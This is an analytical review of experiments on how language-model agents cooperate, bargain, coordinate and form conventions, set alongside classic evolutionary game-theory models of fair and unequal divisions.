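In the later paper *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) built software for running such experiments and used it to test GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 in five languages. They instructed each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, without revealing its partner's instruction. The outcomes depended on the model and the language as well as the game.

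An instruction to cooperate is ambiguous in Battle of the Sexes. If two cooperative agents each choose the other's favourite, they fail to match, just as two selfish agents do. A cooperative agent and a selfish one would match straight away on the selfish agent's favourite.

### One score for six games

Affonso (2026) ran a much wider comparison in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Their coordination scores varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85, where 1 means the players made matching choices in every round.

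Affonso concludes that the models have converged on a similar level of strategic competence, but the coordination score measures this poorly. It combines two versions of Battle of the Sexes, two stag hunts, a focal-point game and matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other if they differ, so two good players match only half the time. If all six games counted equally, a pair that played matching pennies well and matched in every round of the other five would score about 0.92. In the stag hunts, two players who settle for hare get the same coordination score as two who catch the stag.

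The score doesn't show who got the better outcome either. In Battle of the Sexes, a pair that always meets at player 1's favourite scores as high as a pair that takes turns. Affonso defines a second measure, how often a model chose its own favourite, but reports no results for it.

The choice of partners also affects scores. Nine of the most capable models played only against fixed programs, which in Battle of the Sexes always chose one option, always chose the other, or alternated. A model that always chose its favourite option would match the first program every time, the second never and the third half the time, an average of 50%. A model that copied its partner would score much higher but would also be easy to exploit.

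The bargaining games are more informative about fairness. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the money, much as people do. In the Nash demand game, which has the same rules as Schelling's $100 game, they demanded an average of 32–41 of the 100 tokens. OpenAI's newest models offered less in the first game and demanded more in the second, but Affonso gives no figures for them.

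If two players each demand 41 of the 100 tokens, 18 go unclaimed, and if each demands 32, 36 go unclaimed. Most people in Schelling's game claimed exactly half, while these models asked for less on average. Asking for less than half helps a partner only if the partner asks for more than half.

Affonso also reports that, in games between models, how much a model demanded was not linked to how often it cooperated elsewhere. Average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. This evidence is limited, because only 16 mostly cheaper models played one another and none of them cooperated more than 57% of the time. Comparing developers suggests that there may be a link, since Anthropic's best models cooperated far more than OpenAI's newest small ones and also demanded less. Anyone choosing an agent to bargain for them would do better to test its bargaining directly than to infer it from cooperation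 in the prisoner's dilemma.

Test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. The partners that models faced could explain some of the variation between them, but not all of it, because after a partner cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 2%.

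The models also differed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. An arrangement that requires each player to sacrifice something in the final round would therefore fail with Gemini but often work with Claude. Taking turns in Battle of the Sexes avoids this problem because matching is in both players' interest in every round.

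### Deciding who adjusts

Repeated play can cause problems even when all the players want the same outcome. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared people and models in a game where each member of a group names a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players can't talk or see each other's numbers. After each round, they learn either only whether the total is too high or too low, or exactly how far off it is. They have 15 rounds to reach the target.

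Suppose three players learn that their total is 30 too high. If each lowers their number by 30, the total falls by 90 and ends up 60 too low. They could correct the total by each lowering their number by 10, or by having one player lower theirs by 30 while the others stay put, but they have no way to agree on which.

The table shows the average number of rounds groups needed, counting a failure as 15 rounds. Small groups had two or three players and large groups had 10 to 17. The DeepSeek and Llama models reasoned in writing before choosing.

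| Players | Small groups, exact error | Small groups, direction only | Large groups, exact error | Large groups, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.0 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 |
| Mixture of models | 13.8 | 8.4 | 15.0 | 14.1 |

Small groups of models did better than people when players were told only whether their total was too high or too low. Knowing the exact error helped people a great deal but made Llama and the mixed groups do worse. An exact figure is useful only if the players divide the correction between them. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error and model groups about 139%. A total that was 30 too high would become about 7 too high in a human group and about 12 too low in a model group.

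Small mixed-model groups that knew the exact error took longer than groups of any single model, including the weakest. This suggests that the models had incompatible habits, as separately trained reinforcement learners do.

People seem to have found an unspoken division of labour. In large groups that knew the exact error, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer people making corrections. No model did this under any condition. People also improved from one game to the next, while most models didn't. Maini and colleagues later rewarded a Qwen model in training for keeping its number when it gave a sensible reason, and it changed its number less often.

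Staying put is harmless in this game because the whole group shares the success. In Battle of the Sexes, it would reward the more stubborn player, who would get their favourite outcome.

### A sentence before each move

Messages could solve both problems, since agents could say who will adjust or whose turn it is. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested this in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* with four small models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B). In each game, two copies of the same model played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. In half of the 19,200 games, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round, and neither saw the other's message until both had written one.

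Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Most of the difference came from Qwen and Granite, which switched more than 90% of the time without messages. Messages had much smaller effects on Gemma and Falcon, and made them significantly less stable in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story.

Constant switching can look like taking turns. One of the games was Snowdrift, which resembles Chicken and has the following payoffs:

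| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Player 1: B | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the players alternate between the two unequal outcomes, each averages 3. But in most pairs that switched actions every round, both players chose A and then both chose B, which gives each an average of only 1.5. Among pairs of Qwen agents that switched every round, 12% took turns. Even those pairs may not have been trying to share, because two agents that mechanically switch every round will take turns whenever their first choices differ.

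Messages changed how often each outcome occurred in Snowdrift:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 3 and 3 | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| One chooses A, the other B | 1 and 5 | 26.6% | 18.3% |
| Both choose B | 0 and 0 | 25.2% | 6.4% |

The average payoff rose from 2.25 to 2.81. All of this gain came from fewer rounds in which both players chose B, because every other outcome averages 3 per player. Talk also made unequal outcomes less common.

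In a single round of Snowdrift, however, the equal outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to choose A can get 5 instead of 3 by choosing B. The two pure equilibria are the unequal outcomes, which talk made rarer. In the standard theory, cheap talk helps players choose between equilibria, but these messages didn't help the models choose between the equilibria of the single round. For selfish players, a believable promise to choose A would lead to an unequal outcome, because the listener would do best to choose B, and the speaker would then do best to keep the promise and get 1 instead of 0.

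Repetition is one possible explanation. Suppose a player who breaks an agreement to choose A gets 5 once instead of 3, after which the partner chooses B in every later round and the first player gets 1 each time. Breaking the agreement gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so it has no net benefit if the player expects at least one more round. Both players choosing A can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the models didn't know when their game would end.

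The results from the other games suggest a simpler explanation, that messages pushed players towards the mutually beneficial action regardless of each game's incentives. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both players chose A from 42% to 72% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 56% to 83% in the stag hunt, and from 58% to 83% in a game called Harmony. Selfish players in a single round should choose B in the prisoner's dilemma and A in Harmony, whatever their partners do, yet the increase was similar in all four games. The mutually beneficial action was always labelled A, so the label may have contributed.

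If this explanation is right, a selfish partner could exploit these models, each of which played only with copies of itself. In Snowdrift, such a partner could receive the same friendly messages, choose B and get 5, leaving the model with 1.

The meaning of the messages accounts for only part of their effect. Lorè and colleagues replayed the models' decisions with different text in place of the latest message and estimated how likely the models were to switch. For Qwen, a real message from the partner reduced the probability of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, while unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" reduced it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the unrelated text had about the same effect as the real message.

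### When talk doesn't help

In Battle of the Sexes, messages have been less useful. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) compared games with and without messages for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Without messages, pairs of GPT-4o agents almost always failed to match at first but improved markedly over ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and stayed below the level they reached without them. Llama's coordination improved a little without messages and declined slightly with them.

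This is the opposite of what Farrell's theory of announcements predicts, but the evidence is weak. The confidence intervals were wide, and the effect varied by language. Llama did at least as well with messages as without them in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse in English and Arabic. The agents also had instructions to be cooperative or selfish, so the results don't show how they would behave by default.

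In the repeated games in English, GPT-4o's messages averaged about 500 characters and Llama's nearly 700. That is enough to propose taking turns or using random numbers to simulate a coin flip, so lack of space doesn't explain the failures. Counting such proposals would help to explain them, by distinguishing pairs that agree on a rota but don't follow it from pairs that never propose one.

Talk can also fail because somebody lies. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used a stag hunt with four players, each a different model. A player who hunted stag got 10 if all four did and nothing otherwise, while a player who hunted hare always got 3. Each player could broadcast one word before choosing. In an earlier experiment with this game, such messages had raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

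The researchers then made one player say "stag" and hunt hare in all five rounds. This made a successful stag hunt impossible, so the others should have switched to hare once they recognised the pattern. Their rate of hunting stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second, but it was still 38% in the last. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped hunting stag permanently after the first betrayal and earned 2.42 points per round, while Qwen and Llama kept trying and earned 0.45.

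Players' doubts about who had heard what disrupted coordination almost as much as a liar did. In one arrangement, each player saw messages from only two of the other three. All four hunted stag in 5% of rounds when they knew about this restriction, but in every round when they weren't told about it.

The theory of common knowledge may explain this. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%. A player who sees "stag" from both neighbours may still worry that somebody who saw less won't hunt stag, and knows that the others have the same worry. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the restriction, because the version that hid it also left out the number of players. Success was higher in that version even when everyone could see every message (100% compared with 70%).

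A group's success rate can fall even when its agents are still trying to cooperate. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, secretly reversed some players' choices in a stag hunt, in both the public record and the outcome. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, reversing four players' choices cut the success rate to 12%, while the models' original choices would have succeeded 78% of the time. The models had become somewhat more cautious, but the reversals themselves caused most of the drop.

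### Offers that a partner can refuse

Open bargaining gives agents another chance after a disagreement. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, studied it with a game in which three players trade coloured chips. Everyone values a green chip at $0.50, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1 for every other colour. The players take turns proposing a trade, such as four red chips for three blue ones, and the other two can accept or refuse. They can't send any other messages. There are nine proposals, and each player keeps whatever value they gain.

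The researchers tested 216 people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program written for the game. The program, which they call a Bayesian agent, estimates how much the other players value each colour, revises its estimates after every response, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Each group contained only one kind of player.

| Players | Share of the possible gains | Typical proposal |
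|---|---|---|
| People | 54–69% | Equal numbers of chips |
| GPT-4o | Similar to people | Gives more chips than it asks for |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Gives more chips than it asks for |
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Asks for more chips than it gives |

People and GPT-4o gained similar amounts in different ways. People often proposed to swap equal numbers of chips, although such a swap may not benefit both sides equally. A proposer who values blue chips at $0.90 and red chips at $0.20 gains $0.70 by trading a red chip for a blue one, while a partner who values red at $0.50 and blue at $0.40 gains only $0.10. Players could see the number of chips but not each other's values, so a one-for-one swap was the most obvious way to be fair. An equal number of chips was also the most obvious fair choice in Roth's bargaining experiments.

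GPT-4o made generous offers, which other copies usually accepted. Some of its proposals would have left it worse off. It also tended to commit its chips early and then lacked the ones it needed for a better trade later. The Bayesian agents asked for a lot and were often refused, but each refusal used up only one of the nine proposals.

In silent play, by contrast, GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred. The two experiments used different games and different versions of the model, so they don't show that the chance to make offers caused the change. Even the Bayesian agents, which could make explicit offers, left at least a fifth of the possible gains unclaimed, partly because no player knew how much the others valued their chips. The gains are group totals, so they don't show how equally the members shared them.

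No group mixed different kinds of player, so the results can't show whether a generous model would do badly against a tough partner. A more recent experiment, *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), put people and models in the same board game. Four players compete for territory and can make private, non-binding deals in ordinary language. In 82 games, one person played against three models drawn from a group that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

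The models again bargained more softly than people. In matching games without people, they agreed to deals without a counteroffer 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for people in the mixed games. That difference could be due to chance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 79.8% was clearly higher than people's. Models also promised to send troops to help an opponent about six times as often per deal as people did. They kept their agreements about as often as people did (70% compared with 65%).

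A short instruction changed this. When O'Neill and colleagues told a model to push for deals that favoured it, its win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. Telling it to deceive its opponents when necessary raised the rate to 32.7%. Developers who want their agents to win have a reason to add such instructions. But the advantage would disappear if all of them did, because each game has only one winner.

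## Conventions in populations of agents

Models that trade chips or compete for territory deal with the same few partners until the game ends. An agent working for the public would meet many strangers, one after another, and a way of dividing things could spread from one meeting to the next without anyone proposing it. Lewis's account of convention explains why such a practice lasts once everyone expects it, but not which practice a population will reach or whether it will divide things equally.

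Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have studied this question with mathematical models and simulations of very simple agents. Experiments on populations of language models came later and began with conventions such as names, where the agents have no conflicting interests.

### Fair, greedy and modest players

Most of the simple models use the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of a cake. They get what they demand, unless the demands add up to more than the whole cake, in which case both get nothing. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a version with three possible demands, 1/3 (modest), 1/2 (fair) and 2/3 (greedy). The table shows what a player gets.

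| Own demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The players meet at random and don't reason about each other. Demands that earn more than average become more common, as they would if people copied those who were doing well. Theorists call this process the replicator dynamics.

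If everyone demands half, they all get it. A newcomer who demands 2/3 gets nothing, and one who demands 1/3 gets only 1/3, so neither demand spreads.

A population can also settle into a mixture. Suppose a proportion *m* of players are modest and the rest are greedy. Modest players always get 1/3. Greedy players get 2/3 when they meet a modest player and nothing when they meet each other, so they average 2*m*/3. The two types earn the same when *m* is 1/2. If greedy players become more common than that, they earn less than 1/3 and their numbers fall. If they become rarer, they earn more and their numbers rise. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against modest players and averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is less than 1/3. The mixture is therefore stable, although everyone in it averages 1/3 and could have had 1/2. The rest is lost because two greedy players who meet get nothing and two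 modest players leave a third of the cake unclaimed.

In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) estimated how often a population ends up in each state. They ran a finer version of the game, in which the players divide ten dimes, from 100,000 random starting points.

| Final state | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 dimes | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
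| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |

The equal split won in 57–63% of runs, whether the players divided quarters, dimes or pennies. These figures come from treating every starting mixture as equally likely. Nobody knows the starting point of a real population, so the figures describe the model more than any real population.

### Meeting one's own kind

Equal division does much better if players tend to meet others who make the same demand. In Skyrms's formula, a player meets someone who makes the same demand with probability *p* + *e*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of the population making that demand and *e* is the strength of the tendency. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) reports that the mixture of greedy and modest players virtually disappears when *e* is 0.2 or more.

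At *e* = 0.2, a greedy player meets a modest one with probability 0.8*m*, so the two kinds earn the same when *m* is 62.5%. A rare newcomer who demands half meets another fair player 20% of the time and a modest one 0.8 × 62.5% = 50% of the time. The newcomer gets half in both cases, so it averages 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35. That is slightly more than the 1/3 everyone else gets, so fair demands spread. By the same reasoning, they can spread whenever *e* is above 1/6.

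People who live near each other may meet others who use the same strategy without seeking them out. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played with eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 rounds on average. When players instead got new random neighbours every round, it took over in only about 68% of runs.

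Fair players spread at the border with players who demand 4 dimes (modest) or 6 dimes (greedy). A greedy player at the edge has three fair neighbours, from whom it gets nothing, and at most five modest ones, so it gets at most 30 dimes. Fair players just across the border can get 35, because they have five fair neighbours and may have two modest ones. The greedy player therefore copies them, and the fair group grows.

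D'Arms and colleagues object that Skyrms's explanation depends heavily on this tendency to meet one's own kind. Their model also allows players to avoid their own kind, and they argue that his account works less well there. Greedy players would benefit from avoiding each other, since one who always met a modest partner would get 2/3 every time. D'Arms and colleagues also doubt that a habit of demanding half amounts to having a concept of justice.

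### Rare mistakes and long waits

The economist Peyton Young gave a different argument for equal division in 1993. In his model, members of two populations bargain. Each player sees a sample of past demands and usually makes the demand that would have done best against it, but occasionally makes a mistake. Enough mistakes at once can upset any convention, though some conventions take more mistakes to upset. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time the populations spend at the most resilient convention approaches 100%. If the two sides have the same preferences and see equally large samples, that convention is the equal split. In general, it is Nash's bargaining solution, weighted towards the side that sees larger samples.

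The result gives little indication of how long a population would take to reach equal division. Alexander and Skyrms give the example of 10,000 players, some of whom demand 4 dimes and the rest 6. Equal division would take over only after 1,334 of the players demanding 6 happened to try demanding 5 at the same time.

Which convention survives also depends on the kinds of mistakes people make. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares different kinds of mistakes for two groups that must settle on the same contract.

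| | People may try any contract by mistake | People depart only towards contracts they would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| All departures equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Nash solution |
| Costly departures less likely | A new "logit" solution | Equal gains |

A population could thus arrive at any of these rules without anyone preferring it as a matter of fairness.

### Labels that mean nothing

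In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) gave otherwise identical agents a visible label, which the models above lack. They simulated 50 "dark" and 50 "light" agents, who could demand 30, 50 or 70% of a pie. The label had nothing to do with ability or need. Each agent remembered past partners' demands and labels. It chose at random a fifth of the time, and otherwise made the demand that would have earned the most against past partners with the same label as the current one.

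The simulations had the same rules but different random starting points. Four of them reached the following states within 260 periods. "Unsettled" means some agents demanded 70 and others 30, and they clashed frequently.

| Between two dark agents | Between two light agents | Between dark and light |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Equal | Unsettled | Equal |
| Equal | Equal | Dark gets 70, light gets 30 |
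| Equal | Unsettled | Dark gets 70, light gets 30 |

In the last two states, the label has become a class distinction, although no agent dislikes the other group or believes it deserves less. Light agents expect dark agents to demand 70, so light agents do best to demand 30, which makes 70 the best demand for dark agents.

A single agent can't change this by asking for half. A light agent who demands 50 gains on average only if more than 60% of dark partners accept, because 50 × 0.6 is 30, which it could get for certain by demanding 30. A dark agent who remembers 20 demands by light agents, all for 30 or 50, will keep demanding 70 until at least six of the 20 are for 50.

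Axtell and colleagues proved that equal division, both within and between the groups, is still the most common state in the very long run if mistakes are rare, memories are long and the population is large enough. But they didn't measure how long the unequal states last, because escapes were too rare to study even with ten agents in each group. By contrast, agents in a small population without labels could escape the unsettled state in a few thousand periods.

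O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, surveys the research that followed, including her own book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). She explains that without labels, a rule that gives one player more can't become universal, because players can't all demand 2/3 from each other. Labels make such a rule possible, and it is also efficient. In the mixture of greedy and modest players, everyone averages 1/3. If members of one group always demand 2/3 from the other group, they get 2/3 and their partners get 1/3, so the label helps one group and leaves the other no worse off than in the mixture. Myerson's property convention works the same way.

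In many of the models, three conditions are enough for this kind of inequality to arise: people recognise the groups, treat members of different groups differently, and learn to do what benefits them. Since most societies meet all three, O'Connor expects inequality to keep returning after reforms.

Differences in power make an unequal split between groups more likely. If one group loses less when bargaining fails, its members have less reason to learn to make low demands, and they tend to end up with the larger share. The whole group can gain even if only a few of its members have this advantage, because partners apply what they learned from those few to everyone with the same label. A larger share may also give a group more to fall back on in later bargaining.

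Unequal conventions break down if people can change their labels, since those who get less will adopt the label of those who get more. Such conventions are also less likely to arise if labels are hard to read. A label that an AI agent can't fake, such as the verified name of the company that runs it, could therefore support an unequal convention better than a label any agent can adopt. Verification has other benefits, but it would prevent agents from escaping an unequal convention by switching labels.

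### The disadvantage of being outnumbered

Two groups that differ only in size can fare differently. In a population of 18 majority members and two minority members who meet at random, a minority member meets the majority in 18 of every 19 encounters, while a majority member meets the minority in only two of 19. Minority members therefore learn much faster how to deal with the other group. The philosopher Justin Bruner pointed out that this can put them at a disadvantage, because they adapt to the majority before the majority adapts to them. He called this the cultural Red King effect.

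Learning quickly hurts a group if it first learns to demand little. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) simulated groups dividing a resource of 10. Agents could make one of three demands, and their first demands were random. The table shows each demand's average payoff against a partner equally likely to make any of the three.

| Possible demands | Low | Half | High |
|---|---|---|---|
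| 4.5, 5 or 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.33 | 1.83 |
| 3, 5 or 7 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

In the first case, minority members quickly learn to demand 4.5, and the majority then learns that it can demand 5.5. As O'Connor raised the majority's share of the population from 50% to 90%, the majority became nearly certain to get the larger part. A low demand initially does better than the high one if it is above 2.5. This fits her results, in which the minority lost out when the low demand was 3 or more and gained slightly when it was 1 or 2.

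Other assumptions work against the minority. If people are cautious, meaning each extra unit matters less to them than the last, they find a small but certain share more attractive, and the minority's advantage at a low demand of 2 becomes a disadvantage. Suspicion of strangers has a similar effect. O'Connor had some agents make the high demand whenever they met the other group for the first time. With a low demand of 3 and a majority of 90%, the chance that the majority ended up with more rose from 20% to about 85% as this suspicion increased.

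Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin tested the prediction by dividing people into groups of different sizes and having them bargain repeatedly. Minority members tended to do worse. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* presents this as some evidence that the effect occurs in real groups.

### How far to trust the simple models

The main results have held under many changes to the rules. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) notes that classes also emerge when labelled agents on a grid bargain only with their neighbours, even though this arrangement nearly always produced equality among unlabelled agents. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) finds that discrimination can arise in a hiring market even when the agents start with equal skills and bargaining power.

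The direction of the minority effect is less certain. When O'Connor allowed nine demands instead of three, the smaller group had a slight advantage, which reversed only when she made the agents cautious. Because the direction depends on the number of possible demands, the effect can't by itself explain why a particular minority is badly off.

The agents also have no sense of fairness. People who play the demand game in symmetric positions nearly always split equally, and they would presumably apply some of the same fairness to a partner with a different label. Labels can still affect people's choices. Holm found that his Swedish students insisted on their own favourite outcome more often when playing against women. But gender is a distinction with a long history, so his experiment doesn't show that a meaningless label would have the same effect.

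The models' results may also be too optimistic, because the agents in the classes model react to labels without knowing that classes exist. In *Emergence in multi-agent systems, part II*, Dessalles, Galam and Phan (2006) let agents recognise the dominant class once it had formed, and found that class behaviour may then be stable even in the very long run. Language models can describe a social pattern in words, so they are more like these agents than the original ones.

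### Language models agree on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models form conventions. In most of their experiments, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five meetings. The instructions didn't mention a wider population, so the agents had a reason to match their current partner but not to seek a common standard.

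Every population settled on a single letter. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so by the 15th round, and Llama 2 populations took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters. The researchers shuffled the list for every agent at every meeting, so the agents could not have agreed by picking the first item.

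Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, partly because individual agents preferred those letters. When the whole alphabet was available, populations always settled on A, which individual agents strongly preferred. But a bias also emerged in populations whose agents showed no bias individually. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier meetings, choosing between Q and M, picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third meeting, agents picked M 56.3% of the time, and the gap then grew because they encountered M more often and succeeded with it more often.

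The bias came from how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that played M and saw Q, then switched to Q and saw M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped, an agent chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. The two rates would have been equal if the agents had treated the letters alike.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test agents in groups as well as alone, because a model can seem unbiased when tested alone and still push a population in one direction. But the researchers traced this bias by giving single agents made-up histories, so testing individual agents with a wide range of histories could catch some such biases without running a population. This would be harder for real conventions, which have too many possible histories to list.

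### Overturning a convention

The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change everyone's choice. Among the language models, the necessary share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 (a majority of 16 agents out of 24).

Overturning a convention took many more dissenters when the population was using the letter that agents tended towards anyway. In Llama 3.1, this tendency was so strong that populations abandoned the other letter without any dissenters.

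A few dissenting agents might correct a harmful custom if they are well-behaved, or establish one if they are hostile. Figures for people can't establish whether a few agents would be enough, and neither can figures for another version of the same model, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 were at opposite ends of the range.

### How large a group can agree

In 2026, Giordano De Marzo and colleagues studied the effect of group size using ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. As ScienceAlert reports, every agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw all the others' choices and chose again. They had no memory, earned nothing for agreeing and were not told to follow the majority.

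Most models tended to adopt the more popular option anyway, so a small lead could grow until everyone agreed. De Marzo and colleagues found that one number for each model, which they call the majority force, described how strongly its agents were drawn to the popular choice. The same mathematics describes how atoms in a magnet line up, and the researchers used it to estimate the group size beyond which agreement becomes extremely unlikely.

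| Model | Largest group likely to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000, possibly more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested |

These models are now several generations old. More capable models generally stayed coordinated in larger groups, so current models may have a much higher limit on group size, or none that matters in practice.

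The limits are also specific to this task. Ashery and colleagues' agents saw only their own recent partners, but they gained from matching them and could remember what had worked. De Marzo's agents saw the whole group and had no stake in the result. A group that fails to agree under those conditions might agree quickly if its members gained from agreeing.

Agreement isn't always desirable. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep using an inefficient design because it is already common in the code. De Marzo says his group later found a more serious problem, in which populations of individually well-behaved agents settle into harmful states through conformity alone. Removing whatever caused a population to shift into such a state doesn't necessarily reverse the shift.

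### Competing for a limited resource

When agents share a scarce resource, they do badly if they all make the same choice. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) put three or four language models in a game where each repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource, such as electricity. The system overloaded if requests exceeded capacity. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw how many had made requests in recent rounds.

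With four agents and room for two, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Both rates are higher than the 31.25% expected if each agent had tossed a coin, and the Q-learners in the Honey-Jar Game also did worse than chance.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison between larger and smaller models is unreliable, because the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities they gave the agents. The coin is a demanding standard too. It suits an operator who wants to avoid overloads, but they told the agents to maximise their own points, which worked as follows:

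| | Requests fit the capacity | System overloads |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes a request | 1 | −1 |
| Agent stays out | −1 | 1 |

An agent that stays out gains from an overload. If three of the four agents make requests, the system overloads, yet no agent can do better by switching alone. In the equilibrium where all four are equally likely to make a request, each does so about 65% of the time and the system overloads about 57% of the time. The smaller models overloaded the system at close to this rate, so their overloads may reflect the incentives more than poor reasoning. The larger models' overload rate was well above it.

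Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents by their behaviour and found three types, one that requested almost constantly, one that requested moderately often and one that mostly stayed out. They say the agents formed "tribes", although the agents couldn't identify one another or form alliances. The types largely followed the personalities in the agents' prompts. Of the agents told to be optimistic, 73% fell into the first type, while 58% of those told to be cautious mostly stayed out. When three agents competed for one unit, groups of optimists overloaded the system in 89% of rounds and groups of cautious agents in 25%.

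The experiment shows that an instruction that looks harmless can determine which agents get the resource. For agents that mostly stayed out, the longest spell without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them went 100 rounds without ever getting it. A company that told its agent to be considerate could lose its share to other companies' agents.

### From shared names to unequal shares

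The naming experiments show that language models can settle on an arbitrary convention, but they don't test whether conventions are unfair, because every letter gives every agent the same payoff. Mori and Johnson's game has conflicting payoffs but no visible labels, so its agents could not learn to favour one group over another. Ashery and colleagues leave unequal payoffs, and conventions about matters such as gender and race, to later research.

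Their results don't carry over directly to dividing a surplus. With two letters to choose from, agents that failed to match switched letters 97% of the time. Switching is sensible when the aim is to match, but two agents that both demand 70% of a surplus need to make different demands from each other. If both switch to 30%, they leave 40% unclaimed.

Committed minorities might matter more when agents have something to divide. Suppose that in Axtell and colleagues' game, some agents always demand 70 and the rest demand 50. A partner does better by demanding 30 than 50 if more than 40% of the agents it meets always demand 70. When agents have labels, these stubborn agents need to make up only 40% of their own group instead of 40% of the whole population. If the group is a tenth of the population, that is 4% of all agents. Once partners have learned to demand 30 from anyone with that label,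 the group's other members gain by demanding 70 too.

Researchers could look for this in language models by giving each agent a meaningless label and having the agents choose shares of a surplus instead of the letters used by Ashery and colleagues. Runs without labels would show how much inequality the models produce anyway. Swapping the labels between groups would show whether the models favour one label from the start, as they did with the letter M, or whether either group can gain the advantage by chance.
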